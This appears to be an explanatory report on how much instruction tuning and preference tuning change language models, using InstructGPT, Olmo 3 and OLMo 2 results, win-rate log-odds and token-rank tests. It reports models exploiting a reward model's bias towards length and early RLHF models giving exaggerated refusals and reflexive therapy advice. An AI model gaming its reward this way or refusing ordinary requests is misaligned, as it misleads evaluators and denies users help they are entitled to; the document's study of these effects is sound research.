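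In the experiments, reward rose in every setting, but the gain was much smaller among answers of similar length. The share of the gain that remained after accounting for length was especially low on two of the three datasets, WebGPT and RLCD. It was higher on Stack, probably because the SFT model's answers there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

A second experiment replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. It explains that the reward model picks up a bias towards length from the preference data, and training then exploits the bias. This is strong evidence that length drove much of the gain in those experiments. The longer answers may still have been better, since they may have included something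 useful.

Length can also distort how researchers measure the effects of preference tuning. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that GPT-4, a common judge of answers, also rates longer answers higher. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects for this, has a correlation of 0.98 with the rankings from a public site where people vote on answers, up from 0.94 without the correction. The correction changes the scores of open RLHF models most. Without it, a higher win rate after preference tuning may mainly reflect longer answers rather than better ones.

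Preference tuning doesn't have to make answers longer. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues chose preference data that encouraged concise answers. DPO still raised the 32-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7, so longer answers alone can't explain the gain.

Preference tuning can change structure and tone in the same way as it changes length. If people prefer numbered steps to a block of text, the reward model will learn to favour numbered steps, and the tuned model will use them more often. Lin and colleagues trace the use of lists to human feedback, but lists and a warm tone also appear in the example answers for instruction tuning, especially when another chat model wrote them. Finding either in a finished model therefore doesn't show which stage was responsible.

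Refusals show how a reward can push a behaviour too far. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training had made the models too cautious about harm, and they could still have become more helpful.

Bai and colleagues trace this to their data. Refusing takes little skill, because the model only has to recognise a risky request. They had also collected data on harm by asking workers to pick the more harmful of two replies, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. In terms of the formula, a cautious reply was already among the likely answers, and the reward made it the standard one. Although this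 is still only reweighting, it greatly changes the reply received by someone who has mentioned a bad day.

### Learning from answers that are not worth imitating

If preference tuning only adds polish, more instruction tuning on the preferred answers should work about as well. Ettinger and colleagues tested this while developing the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. For each prompt, they took a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, they trained one version with more SFT on the preferred answers alone and another with DPO on the pairs.

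| | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU (exam questions) | IFEval (instruction following) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Further SFT lowered the score on all ten benchmarks. DPO raised seven scores and lowered three, with the largest loss on instruction following. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from, so imitating them made the model worse. The pairs were still useful for DPO because one answer in each was clearly better than the other. They call this method delta learning, after the difference (delta) between the two answers.

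The difference between the two losses may explain this. SFT trains the model to imitate everything in the preferred answer, including its mistakes and habits of phrasing. DPO trains it on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so habits that both Qwen models share largely cancel out, leaving mainly the features that distinguish the stronger model's reasoning from the weaker one's.

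Preference tuning raised the competition mathematics score by 7.5 points, while training the model to imitate the same preferred answers lowered performance. This is good evidence that preference tuning affects more than style. But the average gain was only 2.6 points, and the experiment covers a single checkpoint that had already been trained on over two million SFT examples. Further SFT might also have helped if those earlier examples had been fewer or weaker.

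Ettinger and colleagues go further and say that DPO expanded what the model could solve. They gave the SFT and DPO models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The DPO model solved more problems even with many attempts, so it had not just become more consistent on problems the SFT model could solve within a few tries.

This result is still compatible with reweighting. A model that solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Raising the rate to 5% increases that chance to 81%. The problem would then look newly solvable, even though the SFT model could already solve it occasionally. Distinguishing a new ability from a rare one would take far more than 32 attempts.

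### How much of the size is a setting

In the formula, reward and β appear only as a ratio, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measured the effects of weakening the penalty.

Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question had two reasonable answers, which expressed opposite ends of a cultural value. They trained each model to prefer one end, then tested it on questions left out of training. In one test, they asked the question neutrally. In another, they measured what they call steerability by telling the model which end to follow, and counted a question as a success only if the model could follow each end when told to.

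With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the neutral answers moved almost entirely to the trained end at every penalty strength. Steerability, the model's ability to take the other side on request, varied much more. It stayed above 80% with β = 2 but fell below 25% with β = 0.05. (The paper reports the inverse of β, so its larger values mean a weaker penalty.) Anyone who looked only at the neutral answers would have missed this difference.

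With RLHF on Llama 3.1, the neutral answers also depended on the penalty. The model chose the trained end on 52% of questions with β = 0.2, 69% with β = 0.05 and 92% with β = 0.001. Steerability also fell faster with a weaker penalty.

The size of the reward gap also affects how far preference tuning moves a model's answers. Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs with preference data in which the simulated judges disagreed. On questions about authority, one reward model trained on a 75–25 split gave the majority's answer a median lead of 0.23, while one trained on a 55–45 split gave it a lead of 0.01. Under the formula with β = 0.02, the first lead multiplies the odds of that answer by about 99,000 and the second by 1.6. With the weakest penalty, a 75–25 split moved the neutral answers to 93%, about as far as unanimous judges did (92%), while a 55–45 split moved them to 70%. Preference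 tuning can therefore turn a clear majority among judges into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

Not all the results link a weaker penalty to lower steerability. When the Llama models answered in their own words, steerability under RLHF fell with longer training but not with a weaker penalty. On a scale where 7 means fully following the instruction and 4 means ignoring it, the score fell from 6.28 to 4.31 with the stronger penalty (β = 0.1) but only to 5.38 with the weaker one (β = 0.001). The multiple-choice results for RLHF are also less reliable, because many of the trained models put less than half their probability on the two answer letters.

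SFT can cause the same loss. Training the Llama model towards one end with SFT reduced its multiple-choice steerability from 88% to 0.9%. Brief training on recognising which answer matched which value then raised steerability to 95%, though the model still chose the trained end by default on 90% of questions.

Dierking and colleagues ran each setting once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Also, its developer had already post-trained GPT-4.1 mini. The experiments therefore show how strongly the settings can affect a model, but not how much preference tuning changes a model in an ordinary pipeline.

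Some developers now drop the penalty in reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from Olmo 3's final stage, which came after DPO and used mostly checkable rewards. They describe this as common practice and report that it allowed larger updates without making training unstable. Ahmadian and colleagues warn that removing the penalty makes the text less coherent when the reward comes from a model trained to predict what people like. Both may be right, since a program that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

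Even when training includes the penalty, it may have little effect. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats reduced the reward by only 0.1 points, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With a penalty this weak, the formula puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. Real training stops well short of that, at a point that depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and the number of steps. For Olmo 3's DPO stage, Ettinger and colleagues varied the learning rate and dataset size, found that stopping early was important, and used benchmark scores to pick the best candidates. How much DPO changed Olmo 3 therefore depends partly on which benchmarks they used to choose the checkpoint.

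## Size measured by answer quality

The most direct way to test whether a training stage improves a model's answers is to show people answers from two models and ask which they prefer. The stage's settings affect how much it changes the model, but they don't show whether the answers get better.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI. They used instruction tuning and RLHF to turn GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT. These models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because people judged the bare base model, a prompted base model, the SFT model and the RLHF model on the same requests.

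Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a short story, and most of the rest were questions, requests for ideas, chat or rewriting. For instruction tuning, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained on these rankings. RLHF then trained the instruction-tuned model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts.

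Preference data also had some influence on the two models in between. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 passes through the examples and chose the final checkpoint by its reward-model score. For the prompted version of GPT-3, two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good few-shot prefix, which is a set of examples placed before the request. They used the prefix that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. Both choices probably made the measured effect of RLHF a little smaller, because the contractors' preferences had already influenced the models used for comparison.

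In the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not appeared in training. InstructGPT did best, followed by the SFT model, few-shot GPT-3 and GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of cases and to few-shot GPT-3 in 71%. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3.

### Putting the steps on one scale

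To compare the two changes, the win rates need a scale on which steps can be added. Percentages don't work, because two steps of 80% can't add up to 160%. The usual choice is the log-odds of the win rate p:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of about 1. The reward in RLHF uses the same scale. If every model had a fixed quality score, and the difference between two scores determined how often people preferred one model to the other, the log-odds of successive steps would add up exactly.

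Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT had a 73.4% win rate against their baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the group. This win rate therefore directly measures the effect of preference tuning.

Two further models are versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, large collections of standard language tasks with instructions added. These models can be used to test whether log-odds are additive.

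| Preferred model | Compared with | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| InstructGPT | Few-shot GPT-3 | 71% | 0.90 |
| InstructGPT | SFT model | 73.4% | 1.02 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% | 1.27 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% | 1.32 |
| SFT model | GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 70.2% | 0.86 |
| SFT model | GPT-3 trained on T0 | 73.2% | 1.00 |

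If log-odds add, subtracting the change from preference tuning (1.015) from the total (1.735) leaves 0.72 for instruction tuning. People would then prefer the SFT model to GPT-3 only 67% of the time, and preference tuning would have made the larger change, contrary to the common claim.

However, the log-odds aren't additive in the FLAN and T0 results. The steps from the FLAN model to the SFT model and from the SFT model to InstructGPT sum to about 1.9, which predicts that contractors would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN model 87% of the time, but they preferred it 78% of the time. For T0, the prediction is 88% and the result was 79%. These gaps are too large to be sampling error, since the margins of error on the direct results are 4 points.

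Disagreement among judges could explain this. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so even a much better model will lose some of them. If judges chose at random on a fifth of prompts, no win rate could exceed 90%. If each of two steps were worth 1.5 in log-odds on the other prompts, each would have an observed win rate of 75%, or 1.12 in log-odds. Adding the two observed values gives 2.24, which predicts a 90% win rate for both steps together, but the observed rate would be 86%. Subtracting one step's observed log-odds from the combined figure therefore understates the other step.

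For both FLAN and T0, the log-odds of the direct comparison are about two thirds of the sum of the steps. If the same ratio holds for GPT-3, the two steps sum to about 2.6 and the first change is about 1.6, well above the 1.02 for the second. Two cases are weak evidence for this ratio, but the quality comparisons also suggest that 0.72 is too low for the first change. The FLAN and T0 models received higher quality ratings than GPT-3, and InstructGPT beat them less often than it beat GPT-3. GPT-3 should therefore win less often against the SFT model than the T0 model did, which was 26.8% of the time. That puts the first change at 1.00 or more, so it was probably at least as large as the second.

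RLHF becomes the larger change if the comparison starts from few-shot GPT-3. Plain subtraction puts the effect of instruction tuning at −0.12, which would place few-shot GPT-3 slightly ahead of the SFT model, although Ouyang and colleagues rank it behind. The two-thirds ratio gives a more plausible 0.3, still far below the figure for RLHF. For InstructGPT, then, instruction tuning probably made the larger difference to someone typing a bare request, and RLHF to someone who already had a good prompt.

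### How the examples and prompts affect the result

The FLAN and T0 models also had instruction tuning, on about a million examples each, but their quality ratings were only about the same as those of few-shot GPT-3. Contractors preferred the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the kinds of task. Classification and question answering are common in public datasets because they are easy to score, but they made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Instruction tuning can therefore have a large or modest effect on the same base model, depending on whether the training examples resemble the requests in the test.

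The test prompts came from people using instruction-following models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, and the results did not change significantly.

Instruction tuning made answers worse on a different kind of prompt, the text openings in RealToxicityPrompts, which are used to test whether a model continues them in a toxic way. The SFT model's continuations were the least toxic, but they also fitted the openings worst, and contractors liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may have written very short or degenerate text. Contractors liked the continuations better after preference tuning. The loss from instruction tuning is not very surprising, since continuing a text is what a base model does best, but it shows that whether tuning improves or worsens answers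 can depend on the task.

InstructGPT also had an advantage because the contractors who compared the finished models had helped produce the preference data. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who had produced no training data. The new group ranked the models similarly, so the result does not depend on the original contractors' personal tastes, although both groups came from the same hiring agencies.

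### Olmo 3's scores after each stage

Most recent studies use a language model instead of human judges. The usual test is AlpacaEval 2. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as a set of 805 single questions, with GPT-4 Turbo comparing each answer to one from a fixed baseline model. The score is a weighted win rate, so an answer that the judge gives a 70% probability of being better counts as 0.7 of a win. The report also found that InternLM2's RLHF version scored higher than its SFT version, so DPO is not the only preference-tuning method that can raise the score.

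Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each training stage for Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short answers, and Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter models, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length. The last stage is mainly RLVR, but it also includes rewards from a language-model judge for general chat.

| Benchmark | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Think: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
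|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
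| MMLU (exam questions) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

DPO greatly raised the larger Olmo 3 Instruct model's chat score, but RLVR then reversed more than a third of the gain. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on AlpacaEval 2 also rose with DPO, from 21.8 to 43.3, then fell to 40.9 after RLVR. In log-odds, DPO's gains are 1.0 for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one, close to the 1.02 that RLHF added to InstructGPT. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the InstructGPT figure comes from people comparing two models directly, while the Olmo 3 figures come from a language model comparing the models before and after DPO with a third model.

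The gains extended beyond chat. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model gained 22.5 points from DPO and 32.6 from RLVR. In log-odds of solving a problem, the two gains are almost equal, at 1.32 and 1.35, because a point counts for more in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near the middle.

DPO barely changed the Instruct models' scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a required number of words. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points, and the smaller one gained 0.3. Both changes are within the noise, since Ettinger and colleagues ran several models three times and found a typical standard deviation of 0.9 points on IFEval. The typical standard deviation was 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.2 on MMLU.

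Across the 17 benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues report for both versions, DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score by an average of 10.3 points and the Think model's by 2.0. Instruction tuning had already brought most of the Think model's scores close to their final level. The main exceptions were safety and the two instruction-following tests, where the Think model made nearly all its gains during RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, RLVR lowered the score by exactly as much as DPO had raised it.

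The two versions differ so much partly because of their SFT examples. Ettinger and colleagues took much of the reasoning in the Think model's examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. By imitating them, the Think model could pick up during instruction tuning some of what they had learned in later stages, which left less for its own DPO and RLVR stages to add.

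Ettinger and colleagues also trained the Instruct version from the Think version's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model, giving it a second round of SFT on answers without long reasoning. The Think checkpoint scored 73.5 on AIME 2024, while the Instruct model scored 12.7 after its own SFT. Longer answers tend to score higher on this test, so the drop probably reflects the switch to short answers more than a loss of mathematical knowledge. Some of the large gains that followed may therefore have restored an ability the model had shown before.

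### One checkpoint with different preference data

The size of the gain also depends on the preference data. Ettinger and colleagues took one 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint from the development of Olmo 3 Instruct and applied DPO with several sets of answer pairs. Before DPO, the checkpoint scored 23.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine benchmarks |
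|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| Pairs from OLMo 2 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Newer answers and judge | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Newer answers and judge, with weaker rejected answers | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Delta learning | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs together | 49.8 | 60.4 |

With the same starting model and method, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 11.4 to 26.0 points. Replacing the OLMo 2 pairs with newer ones raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points but slightly lowered the average score, even though the average includes AlpacaEval 2. Ettinger and colleagues think the newer pairs didn't improve the average because nearly all the models that supplied answers were strong, so the preferred and rejected answers were too alike. Choosing worse answers as the rejected ones raised the average by 2 points.

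SFT data can have a similar effect on the first stage. In a test on an OLMo 2 model, instruction tuning on a basic mix of 100,000 examples gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 5.8. Adding examples based on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised it to 19.2. A low chat score after SFT may therefore mean the examples contained too little ordinary conversation, which leaves more for preference tuning to improve.

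### OLMo 2 and the effect of the starting score

For the earlier OLMo 2 models, SFT started directly from the base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports the scores below. Each cell shows the three stages in that order, and the average covers all ten benchmarks in the report.

| Parameters | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36.9, 40.6, 42.7 | 2.4, 9.5, 9.1 | 50.5, 67.1, 70.1 | 13.2, 14.1, 20.7 | 93.2, 89.9, 87.6 |
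| 7 billion | 51.4, 55.9, 56.5 | 10.2, 27.9, 29.1 | 66.9, 73.0, 72.3 | 25.3, 30.3, 32.5 | 94.6, 93.7, 93.3 |
| 13 billion | 56.6, 62.0, 63.4 | 11.5, 38.3, 39.5 | 68.6, 80.2, 82.6 | 29.5, 35.2, 39.2 | 94.3, 90.3, 89.7 |
| 32 billion | 61.7, 68.8, 68.8 | 16.9, 44.1, 42.8 | 72.4, 83.8, 85.6 | 35.9, 46.8, 49.7 | 93.8, 91.9, 85.9 |

DPO raised the average score more than RLVR did at every model size, and its effect grew with size, from 3.7 points at 1 billion parameters to 7.1 at 32 billion. Safety scores fell at both stages in all four models, but the drop is hard to see in the average over ten benchmarks.

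DPO raised the OLMo 2 models' IFEval scores by between 6 and 17 points but hardly changed those of Olmo 3 Instruct. This is probably because instruction tuning had already taken the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct to 87.7, higher than any OLMo 2 model reached after all three stages. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct includes over 136,000 prompts with precise instructions. When Ettinger and colleagues added instruction-following examples to the basic mix in their test on OLMo 2, the IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 74.1 through SFT alone. Either stage can therefore teach instruction following, and the first one with suitable data will produce most of the gain.

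Which stage produces the larger gain can also differ between models given the same training. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS* (2025) gave two finished chat models a further round of SFT and then DPO, using data from a group of open models. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 21.4 points from the extra SFT and 13.5 from DPO, while Gemma-2-9B gained 6.4 and 10.0. Gemma started at 47.4 and Llama at 22.3, so Gemma probably had less to learn from imitation. Both models had already been through post-training, so these gains don't measure the change from a base model, but they show that a model's starting level can determine which stage appears larger.

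### Chat scores for base models

The tables for Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 start after SFT, so they give no chat score for the base model. But a win rate can't be below zero, so instruction tuning can't have added more points than the model scored after SFT. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 10.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, which means instruction tuning added at most 10.2 points. DPO then added 17.7. At the other three sizes, DPO also added more points than instruction tuning could have.

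This result depends on measuring the changes in percentage points. If the 7-billion-parameter base model would have scored 1%, instruction tuning raised its log-odds by 2.4, twice the 1.2 increase from DPO. Points measure how often the judge's choice changes on this particular test, where the strong baseline model beats both the base and SFT models most of the time. Log-odds partly correct for the strength of the baseline, but when a win rate is close to zero, small errors in it change the log-odds a lot.

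Comparing the base and SFT models directly avoids the strong baseline. In the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, base Llama-2-7B won only 2.4% of comparisons with the version that had ordinary instruction tuning, and base OLMo-7B won 4.7%. In log-odds, instruction tuning therefore produced changes of 3.7 and 3.0, about three times the change from preference tuning in InstructGPT. But adding the three hand-written rules to base Llama-2-7B cut its figure to 1.1. As with GPT-3, much of the change from instruction tuning disappears when the base model gets some help.

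*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* shows this on an absolute scale with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives scores for the first question only.

| Model | Bare base model | URIAL, three examples | Six examples | Official instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.25 | 6.95 | 7.81 | 8.27 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.52 | 6.99 | 7.43 | 8.06 |

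Six examples in the prompt closed 77% of the gap for Llama and 59% for Mistral. These are generous estimates of what prompting can do, because the researchers chose three of the examples by searching for those that raised the MT-Bench score itself.

The base models score surprisingly well here, partly because of the decoding settings. The researchers always chose the most probable token after penalizing tokens that had already appeared. When they sampled more randomly, the base model's score fell considerably, while the instruct model's stayed about the same, because post-training had made good answers probable enough that random sampling still produced them. The measured difference between the base and instruct models is therefore larger with random sampling than when the most probable token is always chosen.

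These results don't separate instruction tuning from preference tuning, because the official instruct models may have had both. The Llama-2-7B results from Lin and colleagues come closer, because they compare Vicuna, which had only SFT, with Llama-2-chat, which had SFT and RLHF. The two scored almost the same, so if RLHF were the only difference between them, instruction tuning would account for nearly all of the improvement over the base model. But different teams trained the two models, and Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which had already been through RLHF, so Vicuna's score includes some effects of ChatGPT's preference tuning.

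### What judges reward

All these measures depend on the judge's preference reflecting answer quality. *RS-DPO* (2024) cites agreement of over 80% between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench. This is good enough for many purposes, but the judge could still be biased towards one stage. Suppose people prefer the SFT model's answer in half of comparisons and the DPO model's in the other half, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time. If the judge picks the DPO model whenever it disagrees with people, that model will have a win rate of 70%, or 0.85 in log-odds, although people see no improvement overall.

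Length is the best-known source of such a bias, so *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) lists average answer length beside the AlpacaEval 2 scores. The length-controlled version of the test fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as a separate term, and estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long. The Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 scores above all include this correction, but it does not adjust for other features of style, such as headings, lists or a confident tone.

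The preference data for Olmo 3 had the same bias towards longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that in a fifth of their judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Pairs from delta learning, which involved no judge, had a similar bias because the larger model wrote more. For the Instruct models, the team removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This made the models' answers much shorter and lowered their scores on some benchmarks, especially in mathematics, but in informal tests the team almost always preferred the shorter answers. If they had chosen the model by benchmark scores alone, DPO would have looked more effective but produced a model they liked less.

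Scores can also be circular when similar judges are used in training and testing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes using GPT-4o to rate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and these ratings determined the preference pairs. AlpacaEval 2 then used another GPT-4 model to judge the trained model's answers. If both judges give higher ratings to the same style, DPO will teach the model that style and its test score will rise. Instruction tuning can benefit too when a GPT model writes the example answers, as happened for part of Olmo 3's data, but DPO trains directly on the judge's choices. The overlap therefore probably inflates the measured effect of preference tuning more than that of instruction tuning.

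Human judges can cause the same problem. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that no one could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size of the ball and its distance from the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward answers that express uncertainty. The reward model would then have learned to favour hedging, and RLHF would have made it more common. Contractors with the same instructions judged the finished model, so part of InstructGPT's win rate may come from hedging that its users would have found unhelpful.

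## Size measured by next-token predictions

Researchers can read next-token probabilities directly from the models, so this measure doesn't depend on a judge as a win rate does. Two models can agree on most tokens and still produce completely different answers, so the high agreement between base and tuned models doesn't establish that post-training has little effect on behaviour. Comparing each tuned model with the base also doesn't show how much the tuned models differ from each other.

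### The token-rank test

In 2023, Lin and colleagues ran the test that led them to try prompting a base model with URIAL. It has four steps:

1. The tuned model answers a request, always picking its most probable token.
2. The base model reads the request and the tuned model's answer up to some position, then assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The researchers look up how the base model ranks the token that the tuned model picked there. They call the token unshifted if it ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.
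4. They repeat this for every position in the answer.

Suppose someone asks "What do bees eat?" and the tuned model replies "Great question! Bees eat nectar and pollen." The table shows invented ranks for this reply.

| Tuned model's token | Base model's first choice | Base model's rank for the tuned model's token | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | What | 60 | Shifted |
| question | question | 1 | Unshifted |
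| ! | . | 2 | Marginal |
| Bees | Bees | 1 | Unshifted |
| eat | eat | 1 | Unshifted |
| nectar | nectar | 1 | Unshifted |
| and | and | 1 | Unshifted |
| pollen | pollen | 1 | Unshifted |
| . | . | 1 | Unshifted |

Seven of the nine tokens are unshifted. The base model would not have started with "Great", but it easily predicts "question" after that word. It also predicts the words for what bees eat.

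Lin and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat with its base model on 1,000 requests. Of the tokens, 77.7% were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted, so 92.2% were in the base model's top three. In the answer to a request for the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" and the details of its size were mostly unshifted. The shifted tokens mainly affected style or safety. They included "Hello" and "Thank", linking words such as "However", and refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry".

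Llama-2-Chat had both SFT and RLHF. Lin and colleagues also tested two models that had only SFT: Vicuna, against the same Llama 2 base, and Mistral-Instruct, against base Mistral. They report that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted across the three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their own figures for Llama-2-Chat. *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a web page about the same project, puts the share of stylistic tokens at about 5% to 8%. The three tuned models also shared many shifted tokens.

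These shares count changes in rank, so they miss some large changes in probability. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.3 and tuning raises it to 0.95, the token counts as unshifted, even though far fewer continuations are now plausible.

### Why similar distances from the base are not enough

The SFT models and the RLHF model are about equally far from their base models, but this doesn't show that RLHF adds almost nothing to SFT. Two models can be equally far from the same base model and still differ more from each other than either does from the base.

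The share of tokens at which each of two models differs from the base also doesn't determine how much the two differ from each other. Suppose an SFT model and an RLHF model are given the same text, and each model's top prediction differs from the base model's at 22.3% of positions, the rate for Llama-2-Chat. The two models' top predictions could match everywhere, if both models depart from the base at the same positions and with the same tokens, or differ at 44.6% of positions, if they depart from it at entirely different positions.

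KL divergence makes the problem worse because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose the reply to a borderline medical question can start with either "Sure" or "Sorry".

| Model | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SFT | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| RLHF | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The divergence of each tuned model from the base is 0.64 nats:

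0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.50) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.50) = 0.64

The divergence of the RLHF model from the SFT model is 4.50 nats, seven times as large:

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.99) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.50

The RLHF model's KL divergence from the base model is 0.64 nats, and the base model's from the SFT model is 1.61 nats. The sum, 2.25 nats, is half the RLHF model's direct divergence from the SFT model. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which would prevent the direct divergence from exceeding the sum.

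The token-rank test would also miss this difference. One model nearly always helps and the other nearly always refuses, but both words are the base model's top two predictions, so neither would count as shifted.

A direct comparison of Vicuna with Llama-2-Chat wouldn't isolate RLHF either, because their SFT data also differed.

### How one early token can change the whole answer

In the token-rank test, the base model never writes its own response. If it chooses a different token from the tuned model, the researchers record the disagreement and give it the tuned model's token to continue from. In the bee example, the base model would have written "What", perhaps followed by "do wasps eat?", and never mentioned nectar. One token in nine counts as shifted, but a user of the base model would see a question instead of an answer.

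Small rates of disagreement also add up quickly over an answer. If the tuned model's token is the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time, and disagreements are spread evenly and independently, the first disagreement comes at about the fifth token on average. The chance of 100 tokens without a disagreement is about 1 in 90 billion. Once the base model writes a different token, its later choices depend on the text it has written, and its answer may or may not return to the same content.

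Lin and colleagues found that the two models' predictions became more similar as the answer went on. Averaged over the 1,000 requests, KL divergence fell and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose, approaching 1 near the end. That token's average rank in the base model's predictions was below 5 soon after the fifth token. They take this as support for the view that alignment is superficial.

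Part of this convergence comes from the test itself. In the earlier picture of a base model as a mixture of document types, the request alone gave a 10% probability of a question-and-answer page. Suppose "Great question!" is 100 times as likely to come next on such a page as in the other kinds of document. After reading those words, the base model should raise the probability of a question-and-answer page to

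(0.10 × 100) / (0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 1) = 92%

This is close to the 95% assumed for the tuned model, although the base model has had no further training. By this point the base model has the start of the tuned model's answer as its prompt. The similarity later in the answer shows that the base model can continue an answer the tuned model has started, but it doesn't show what the base model would have written alone.

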